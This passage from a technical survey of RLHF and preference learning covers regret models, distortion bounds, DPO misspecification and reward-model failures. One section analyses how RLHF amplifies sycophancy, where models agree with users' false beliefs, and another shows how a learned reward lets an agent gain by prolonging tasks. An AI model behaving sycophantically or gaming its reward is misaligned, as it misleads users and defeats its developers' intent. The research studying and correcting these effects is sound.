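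The guarantee depends on the measure of distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but do have to decide when two answers count as close. In the running example, the choice of distance sets C's weight and can determine the winner, just as sampling did. With a poor measure, opposites could also count as duplicates. A text encoder may place "you should" and "you should not" close together because they differ by one word, even though annotators see them as opposites.

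Pairwise methods have a milder version of the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can change it, no matter how close they are to the original.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a robot at work, the usual model assumes that each clip has a fixed score equal to the sum of its rewards. It applies the logistic function to the difference between the scores to get the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. Someone who watches a person buy a lottery ticket and win may still think that buying it was a mistake.

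They model this with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Write V*(s) for the most reward that one can expect to earn from situation s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − (reward earned + V*(end)),

and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁). Suppose every move costs 1 point until a vehicle reaches its goal. Two clips of two moves each earn −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But if one clip contains only the best moves, with a regret of 0, and the other only bad moves, with a regret of 4, the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first.

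Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple driving game on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. They also prove that with unlimited data from people who choose by regret, the method finds a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Summed reward has no such guarantee in several settings, for example if the choices contain no randomness. However, the regret model makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise a good decision.

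*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose between clips by regret but developers fit a model that assumes they choose by summed reward. The learned number for each action then estimates how much worse that action is than the best one available, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. If the fit is exact, maximising the total still leads to the best actions. But when the clips are all the same length, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices, so the learned numbers may include a positive constant. An agent can then increase its total by prolonging the task.

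The reward and regret models of human preference make identical predictions when a language model's whole answer counts as one action. An answer's regret is then V*(prompt) minus its reward, and V*(prompt) cancels because it is the same for both answers being compared. The predictions differ for agents that take many steps, where an annotator might prefer a careful run that failed because of a server outage to a reckless one that happened to work.

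### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the rules and rewards of a similar driving game, then encouraged them to compare routes by summed reward or by regret. In the mildest version, they changed only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

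| Method | People per group | Moved choices towards summed reward | Moved choices towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people, then testing them in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people, then testing them in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

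When the matching model was used to learn rewards from people's choices, the learned rewards improved in seven of these eight cases. The exception was training people to use summed reward in the same game. They followed the model more closely, but the learned reward got worse, which the researchers attribute to gaps in what summed reward can recover.

Training people to choose by regret may have failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret tired them out. Training also had less room to change their choices, since people already seemed to lean towards regret without it. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained participants better than the summed-reward model fitted people trained to use it. This is perhaps the study's clearest evidence of how people choose by default, though each group had only ten people.

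How well a single score fits human judgments depends partly on the interface and instructions used to collect them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people express their underlying rewards, not the rewards themselves. This claim is easier to check in a game, where the researchers set the rewards, than on a divisive question, where the wording could change what people think they are being asked to value.

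### Stating the criterion

If judgments shift because people apply different criteria, developers can state the criterion and give it to the reward model along with the prompt. The reward becomes r(x,c,y), where c is the criterion, such as accuracy or brevity. This can remove a cycle caused by different criteria deciding different comparisons, since each criterion can have its own consistent order. It doesn't help when people disagree while applying the same criterion. In the running example, annotators told to choose the most helpful answer could still split 60–40 over the verdict.

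The judge also has to follow the instruction. Tripathi and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to judge only whether answers met a list of formatting requirements. They then gave the judges pairs of answers that both met all the requirements, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4–7.3% of direct comparisons, although the instructions allowed ties and warned against favouring length. When the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, the two ratings matched in 85–93% of cases.

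In a second test, on MT-Bench, the researchers rewrote the answer a judge had rejected in one of these styles without changing its content. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% when they rated the answers separately. Separate ratings may look steadier partly because a seven-point scale is so coarse that two good answers can both get a 7. Even so, these judges had an explicit criterion and mostly failed to apply it when they saw two answers side by side.

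### How large the departures are for people

The best measurements of cycles concern language models acting as judges, and they don't transfer to people. Human votes in the Moral Machine depart widely from a single ordering, but the voters faced a stark moral dilemma and had to choose. The evidence about regret comes from games with known rewards. Neither source measures how often human choices between chatbot answers form cycles. Dong and colleagues used human judgments of chatbot dialogues, but the loss of agreement they measured combines the effect of cycles with the effect of preferences that form no cycles but don't fit the logistic curve.

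Ordinary preference data can't show whether people's judgments form cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because most pairs have a single vote. If each majority in a cycle is two-thirds, distinguishing all three from an even split at the usual 95% level takes about 35 votes per pair, or 105 in all. If the majorities are only 55%, it takes about 1,150 votes in all, which would cost roughly $1,150 at Lambert's price of a dollar per comparison. Finding out whether the cycle exists within individuals' judgments or comes from pooling different people's votes would also require asking the same people about all three pairs more than once.

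## How much users lose, and whether pairwise votes could prevent it

A preference model can predict votes perfectly and still lead to a policy that serves people badly, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose answer y wins 60% of votes against answer y'. With a logistic link, this could mean that y is worth 0.405 more than y' to everyone, and that each person picks y 60% of the time. It could also mean that y is worth 4.08 more to 61% of people and 8.27 less to the other 39%. On average, y is better by about 0.41 in the first population and worse by 0.74 in the second. A general preference model that predicts 60% is correct for both populations, and no model fitted to these votes can distinguish them.

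The information is lost because the logistic curve flattens. Someone with a gap of 4.08 already picks the answer they prefer 98% of the time, so doubling the gap barely changes how they vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises with any link that isn't a straight line, even with unlimited votes on a single pair of answers.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which pairwise votes don't record. They asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. On a standardised scale, the annotators' values for two of the pairs were 6.34 and 0.13, though each pair would count as one win in an ordinary preference dataset. In the first pair, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was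 only a spreadsheet error message. In the second, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the preferred one was a little more formal and informative.

Annotators took only 6–10% longer to give an amount than to choose. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO on the choices alone. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, but it shows that the amounts were more than noise. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer weighing improvements on one prompt against improvements on another, not users who disagree. To make annotators comparable, they divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. If one group of users simply had more at stake than another, this step would erase the difference.

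### Distortion

If votes can't identify the best answer on average, developers can still ask how far from the best they might end up. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ(η·(u(y) − u(y'))).

Here η measures how sharply choices follow utility. If a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6. All users share the same η, but their utilities can differ in any way. The distortion of a training method is the ratio

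best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

for the population on which the method does worst, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what they could have had.

Randomness in annotators' choices is useful here because it depends on how much they care. In the college admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, mentioning Pell Grants matters ten times as much to low-income students as to the others, so their stakes can be represented as 1 and 0.1. If every student always picked the answer they preferred, the answer mentioning the grants would get 20% of the vote. With η at 4.6, low-income students still pick that answer 99% of the time, but the others care so little that they pick it 39% of the time, and it wins with 51% of the vote. With η at 10, the other students choose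 more consistently and the answer loses with 42%. Annotators who choose more consistently therefore reveal less about how much they care. In classical voting theory, where voters always follow their utilities, Borda's rule has unbounded distortion.

### The bounds without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores always gives the answer with the highest Borda score, and Nash learning produces a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is

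D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For the Bradley-Terry method they prove an upper bound of D(η)², and show that for large η the worst case is at least about η. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between about η and the order of η².

| η | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry scores |
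|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, the curve lies below its tangent at 0, whose slope is η/4, and above the line joining its two ends, whose slope is σ(η) − ½. Call this second slope s. For a user who values one answer at u and another at v, it follows that

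σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4)·u − s·v.

The right-hand side is linear, so it can be averaged over users and answers. Write W for a policy's average utility, π for the Nash policy and π* for the policy with the highest average utility. Then

P(π≻π*) − ½ ≤ (η/4)·W(π) − s·W(π*).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, including π*, so the left-hand side can't be negative. Rearranging gives W(π*)/W(π) ≤ η/(4s), which equals D(η).

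The proof for Bradley-Terry scores has to compare the Borda winner with the best answer indirectly, by comparing each with the pool of sampled answers. The Borda winner beats a random answer from the pool at least half the time, which limits how much better the pool can be than the winner. The winner also does at least as well against the pool as the best answer does. Each comparison with the pool contributes a factor of up to D(η), so the bound is D(η)².

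No method can do better than D(η) if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers. An example with η = 4.6 and a hundred answers shows why. One special answer is worth 1 to 18.7% of users and nothing to the rest. Each of the other 99 is worth 0.1 to the remaining 81.3% and nothing to the minority. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel exactly, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but the votes don't show which answer is special, so any method can only guess and loses a factor of about 2.3. Making the majority's stake smaller brings the loss up to the 2.34 in the table.

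With two or more comparisons per user, a method could in principle find the special answer from the pattern of each user's choices. But the same lower bound still holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer. Nash learning and Bradley-Terry scores are two such methods.

### How a KL limit can make the loss exponential

Gölz and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they show is equivalent, and compare each policy with the best one inside the same limit. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee whatever the starting model, the limit or the choice of pairs. The worst case for standard training becomes exponential in η.

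Their construction has three possible answers. In one version, with η = 10, nearly everyone values an excellent answer at 1, a fair answer at 0.1 and a niche answer at 0. Three users in 10,000 value the niche answer at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Developers sample the excellent answer about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, so almost every comparison involving the fair or the niche answer is against the excellent one, and hardly any are between the two. Both almost always lose to the excellent answer, but the niche answer wins 0.035% of the time and the fair answer only 0.027%, because of the few users who value the niche answer highly. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer higher, even though 73% of users would prefer the fair answer in a direct comparison.

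Now suppose the starting model gives the fair and niche answers about half the time each, and gives the excellent answer so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can give it often enough to matter. The policy can still move freely between the other two. Standard training moves it to the niche answer, which has an average utility of 0.0003. The fair answer would have given users 0.1, more than 300 times as much. Nash learning compares the two answers within reach and picks the fair one.

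The reward model again fits the more common comparisons at the expense of the rarely compared pair. The loss can be even worse if developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for any η, some ways of choosing pairs make the distortion of standard training arbitrarily large. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by Bradley-Terry scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

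The guarantee for Nash learning also has limits. With a KL penalty, the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from the starting model than the trained policy is, so training that left the model unchanged would count as perfect. The guarantee also assumes unlimited comparisons. With a finite number, the bound has an extra error term that grows as the rarest answer becomes rarer in the data, and most answers a language model could give are very rare.

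### The reply: sample from the starting model

Haghtalab also co-wrote *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which argues that the exponential loss isn't inherent in RLHF but comes from a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the starting model gives. In the example above, the fair answer makes up half of the starting model's output but only 0.0045% of the answers sampled for comparison.

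The paper measures the mismatch with a number B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. It analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the policy is trained. In what the paper calls a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion is of the order of η·B, ignoring logarithmic factors, with matching upper and lower bounds. B grows slowly because it is a logarithm. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one source as in the other, B is about 2.3. The fair answer alone has a ratio of 11,000, so B is at least 9.3, and the excellent answer makes it far higher.

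When the two sources match, the distortion is on the order of η, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the conditions for this result: developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the starting model, η is at least 1, and the reward model has unlimited comparisons. The paper also notes that the result doesn't give the exact factor that Gölz and colleagues prove for Nash learning, so the two methods could still differ by a constant factor.

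In the three-answer example, matching helps because when the sampled answers come from the starting model, nearly all the comparisons are between the fair answer and the niche one. The fair answer wins 73% of these, so it gets the higher score. Clipping can help even without a match. A floor above both low scores would make the fair and niche answers tie, so the policy would keep its even split between them and users would lose a factor of 2 instead of more than 300. The theorem covers training with clipped rewards, so its guarantee doesn't extend to developers who leave scores unclipped.

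Developers who collect votes on their own model's answers can come close to the matching condition, while those who train on a public dataset of other models' answers may be far from it. Deliberately pairing good answers with bad ones, as Sun and colleagues did in some of their experiments, also breaks the assumption that the two answers in a pair are independent. According to the paper's lay summary, a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

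### What worst-case ratios say about typical users

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for a particular population. In the running example, annotators always pick the answer they prefer, so η is infinite and neither method has a finite guarantee. Either of the following sets of utilities could have produced these votes.

| | Majority's utility for A, B, C | Minority's utility for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
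|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority has more at stake | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Minority has more at stake | 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

If annotators compare all pairs equally often and there is no KL penalty, Bradley-Terry training gives B and Nash learning gives A. The Bradley-Terry policy loses a factor of 6 in the first case, and the Nash policy loses a factor of about 7 in the second.

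These ratios also depend on what counts as zero. If we add 1 to every utility in the second case and halve the result to keep the numbers between 0 and 1, nobody's preferences change, but the averages become 0.53 for A and 0.72 for B, and the loss shrinks from a factor of 7 to a factor of 1.35. Shirali and colleagues similarly object that training for the worst-off group depends on an arbitrary constant. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore hard to interpret unless zero has a definite meaning, such as a useless answer.

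Measured losses are much smaller than the worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. They then tested policies on other people's ratings, for the population as a whole and for five overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. The group that did worst would have had 28% more average utility under the best single policy for that group than under Nash learning. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, apart from ties, so the theory gave no guarantee here. With η at 4, the figure was 27%. They chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. They didn't test a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF would have done better or worse. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the answers a language model can give.

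### Who bears the loss

Average utility does not measure how evenly benefits are shared. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both answers have an average utility of 2. Someone who cares about equality could instead multiply people's utilities together, a standard called Nash welfare (related to Nash learning only in name). With one person from each half, the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

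A policy can reach the highest possible average while leaving most people with nothing. In the example with a hundred answers, the special answer has the best average but is worthless to 81% of users. A method with no distortion would always give that answer.

The coffee study shows a milder version of this in real ratings. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group did better with a policy that served the four coffees equally often than with Nash learning. In a parallel test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played users of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

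| Distortion for the worst-off group | Coffees | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Giving every option equally often did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

The last row is the method Brodkey and colleagues propose. It keeps a separate policy for each group, and every comparison updates the policy of every group the annotator belongs to. Each user then gets a weighted blend of their own groups' policies. With enough data, every group gets the D(η) guarantee at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members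 of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. However, developers have to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst case is no better than before.

Another option is to limit how much anyone can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's gain or loss against a policy that chooses between two answers by coin toss. It assumes a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A policy's effect on everyone can then be summarised by one number per feature, and each person's gain is the sum of those numbers, weighted by that person's own feature weights. This makes it straightforward to maximise average utility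 while ensuring, for example, that no group loses more than a set amount.

For instance, suppose 60% of users gain 1 when the policy gives A instead of B, and 40% lose 1. Always giving A leaves the majority 0.5 better off than a coin toss and the minority 0.5 worse off, for an average gain of 0.1. If the rule caps the minority's loss at 0.2, the policy can give A at most 70% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.04. To set the cap, developers need to know how much each group could lose, on a scale comparable between groups, and anonymous pairwise votes don't contain that information.

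## When the model's form causes the failure and when the data do

When a model behaves badly after preference training, its developers can collect more comparisons, change the form of the reward model, or change the annotators and their instructions. Each fixes a different kind of failure. More comparisons don't help if training would go wrong even with every preference probability known. The clearest cases of this involve pairs on which everyone agrees.

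### When the reward model overrules everyone

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a Bradley-Terry fit with unrestricted scores ranks the two correctly, because it follows the Borda order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this guarantee does not hold when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A developer who freezes a language model and trains only the small layer on top has a linear reward model.

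Suppose four answers are each scored from 0 to 100 on directness and evidence. Three quarters of annotators value each point of directness at 1 and each point of evidence at 2. The other quarter dislike directness, so they value each point of it at −2 and each point of evidence at 1.

| Answer | Directness | Evidence | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 50 | 190 | −130 |
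| L | 50 | 50 | 150 | −50 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| N | 9 | 11 | 31 | −7 |

Annotators split 75–25 on five of the six pairs, and on the sixth everyone prefers N to M. With unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best linear fit weights each point of directness at 0.0127 and each point of evidence at 0.0092, so it scores M above N.

M leads by only 0.004, but the same weights apply to every other answer. Suppose one answer has 70 for directness and 30 for evidence, and a second has those numbers reversed. Both groups prefer the second, because both value a point of evidence more than a point of directness, but the reward model scores the first 0.14 higher.

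Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the cause to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, pairs that differ a lot have more influence than pairs that differ a little. K and M are 80 points apart on directness and 40 on evidence, while M and N are one point apart on each, so ranking M and N correctly would barely reduce the loss. The failure can also occur without disagreement. In their smallest example, which has one annotator and three answers, a cap on the size of the weights is enough to reverse that annotator's preference. Developers often use similar caps or penalties to prevent overfitting.

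Taking a majority vote before the fit makes a linear reward follow the majority's ranking whenever some linear reward can produce that ranking. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no linear method can always respect unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority, which is the same at 51% as at 100%.

The paper offers a voting rule instead. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it picks the answer with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. In the example, the result is K, L, N, M. The rule runs in reasonable time, but it depends on which preferences are unanimous, so one careless click could remove an answer's protection against being ranked below an answer that everyone else considers worse.

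Unanimity is rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A linear reward could then score an answer higher than the alternative even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the networks' parameters. In the proofs, everyone agrees which of two nearly identical answers is better, but the other answers constrain the function so tightly that it must slope the wrong way between those two. The construction needs 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A larger function therefore needs more answers to go wrong, but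 language models can produce a practically unlimited number. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers of any fixed size. Their proofs show that the failure is possible but don't estimate how often it happens.

They also found a repair for linear rewards. Each comparison defines an arrow in feature space from the rejected answer to the chosen one. If the arrows cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted linear reward never contradicts a unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody has compared. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, and in the example above that step alone ranks N above M. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Even with such data, the fitted reward can still contradict the majority's ranking, although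 *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits the paper with ensuring that the reward follows both unanimous and majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy aren't sure that following the majority would be desirable here, since the reward would switch entirely from one group's values to the other's as a group's share passed 50%.

### How DPO can make a policy worse

DPO can fail even when annotators share one true reward and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can represent any Bradley-Terry preferences, but they assumed a policy that can set the probability of each answer separately. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others.

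Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that with unlimited data DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express. They measure closeness as Pukdee and colleagues do in their closest-fit theorem, so the reward function DPO finds again depends on how often developers compare each pair.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the middle, best and worst answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and any change that makes the middle answer more likely makes the best one less likely. Suppose most comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst. Annotators prefer the middle one 73% of the time, and the policy can match this only by raising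 θ.

The table works out this example with β at 1. The last two rows don't depend on how often developers compare each pair.

| Training | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, with 20 times as many middle–worst comparisons | 16% | 55% | 29% | 1.86 |
| DPO, equal comparisons | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
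| AuxDPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

The policy starts to move the wrong way once the middle–worst pair gets about 3.6 times as many comparisons as each of the other pairs. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward like this, however limited the policy is. Leaving the starting model unchanged incurs no KL penalty, so any policy that beats it on reward minus penalty must have an average reward at least as high.

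AuxDPO, the researchers' remedy, adds an adjustable number to the implied score of each answer in the data, so the policy no longer has to account for every preference by itself. A penalty keeps these numbers from replacing changes the policy could make. In the example, the penalty forces the best and middle answers to have the same added number. The three true gaps then fit exactly, and θ is −0.5 however the comparisons are distributed. AuxDPO matches reinforcement learning only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point, which is why the two differ in the table.

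Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback's general instructions and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 47% and AuxDPO 52%. These gains are useful, but they don't prove that DPO's limited form caused its lower accuracy. AuxDPO adds two adjustable numbers for every comparison, which could help in other ways, such as by reducing the effect of mistaken labels.

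### The same opinions, sampled differently

In the DPO example, the policy's form makes an error unavoidable, and the choice of comparisons determines what the error is. The same is true of reward models. Munos and colleagues prove that if the best Bradley-Terry fit gets even one pair wrong, sampling the same answers in different proportions will change the scores.

The proof starts from the fact that a fit always matches each answer's average win rate in the pool. In the running example, with equal shares of A, B and C, A's true and fitted averages are both 57%, counting a comparison of A with itself as a tie. If B's share rises to two thirds and A's and C's fall to a sixth each, A's true average rises slightly to 58%, because A beats B 60% of the time. The old scores imply an average of 49%, because they give A only a 42% chance against B. The old scores therefore no longer fit, although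 nobody's preferences have changed. If they had been right about every pair, the two averages would have stayed equal.

C makes up part of the pool, and A and B have equal shares of the rest. B outranks A only if C's share is more than a fifth of the pool. The policies in this table come from a starting model that gives each answer equally often, trained with β at 0.1.

| C's share of the pool | B's lead over A in score | Policy gives A | Policy gives B |
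|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.21 | 89% | 11% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 33% | 0.31 | 4% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.76 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Developers who train in rounds can run into this without noticing. If the pool starts with equal shares, the first round produces a policy that gives B 96% of the time and almost never C. If the developers then collect comparisons between that policy's answers, nearly all the informative ones are between A and B, and A wins 60% of them. The new reward model scores A about 0.41 higher than B. When the developers train the original model with this reward model, the resulting policy gives A 98% of the time. They might conclude that opinion had shifted between rounds.

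A general preference model largely avoids this problem because it estimates P(A≻B) from comparisons of A with B, however common C is. Munos and colleagues qualify this, saying that such a model "essentially" doesn't depend on how the comparisons are sampled. In practice, a preference network has limited capacity, and when it can't fit every pair, it will fit the common ones best.

Munos and colleagues also give an example in which reward training looks wrong although the reward model is perfect. Three answers have true Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers gives the highest average score, 0.73 against 0.69 for always giving the third, but the third answer beats this mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. Maximising average score and maximising win rate are different goals for a constrained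 policy, so losing slightly more than half of comparisons doesn't prove that the reward model is misspecified.

### Sycophancy that starts in the labels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If annotators favour agreeable answers, even a perfectly specified reward model with unlimited data will score those answers higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how such a bias passes from the labels to the trained policy.

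Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the chance that the starting model agrees with it. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree, and m₀ for the average over answers that correct the user. After training, the ideal policy agrees with probability

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

So agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If every agreeing answer scores 1 point above every correction and β is 1, a starting rate of 30% rises to 54%, and one of 1% rises to 2.7%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.1, the 1% rate rises to over 99%. Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that a starting model confident of the facts is nearly immune therefore holds only for weak training.

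The formula averages exponentials of the scores, so a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while a tenth of the corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. With β at 10, training makes agreement slightly more common, because agreeing answers score higher on average. Lowering β to 1 makes agreement much rarer after training, because the policy shifts to the few corrections that score 5.

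Shapira and colleagues connect the scores to the labels using pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, each with one agreeing answer and one correction. For each pair, they take the log of the odds that annotators pick the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, this average equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections.

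A simple win rate can favour agreement even when the reward model penalises it on average. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win 0.1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons overall, but the reward model penalises them on average because their average log-odds of winning are −0.33.

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the link between labels and reward can break. The researchers' counterexample has two agreeing answers, one common and one rare, and two corrections, also one common and one rare. The table shows how often annotators choose the agreeing answer.

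| | Against the common correction | Against the rare correction |
|---|---|---|
| Common agreeing answer | 36% | 98% |
| Rare agreeing answer | 41% | 13% |

The average log-odds are +0.32, which indicates a bias towards agreement, mainly because of the pair in which the agreeing answer wins 98% of the time. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these preferences exactly. The best fit predicts 58% for that pair and gives agreement an average reward about 0.07 lower than correction. Agreeing answers win 48% of these comparisons overall, so whether the labels favour agreement depends on the measure used.

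Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias towards agreement in the preference data carries over to the learned reward even when the reward model's form is wrong. Suppose every true and fitted probability for the compared pairs of responses lies between 10% and 90%, and the fit is off by 5 percentage points on average. The reward then favours agreement whenever the average log-odds of preferring agreement exceed 0.56, which corresponds to a 64% preference for agreement on a typical pair.

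The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. A language model wrote 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections to each prompt, and three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best of a growing number of sampled answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

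This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward changes behaviour in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence that the tilt came from the annotators, because the experiments didn't examine the labels used to train the reward models. The reward models may have been unable to identify the right answers, or they may have given higher scores to the encouraging tone of the agreeing responses. A reward model also usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it could have inherited a bias toward agreement. The rate of tilted prompts was similar for reward models built on three different base models, so a quirk of one base model is an unlikely explanation, but the tilt could still come from something all three learned before preference training.

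Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the labels unchanged and subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with the user. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β·log(m₁/m₀). In the example where every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher, the penalty is exactly 1, and the policy agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't reduce sycophancy already in the starting model. The researchers haven't yet tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training better than cruder penalties do.

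### Who labels, and what happens to the labels

Developers can also lose information between collecting the judgments and fitting the model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

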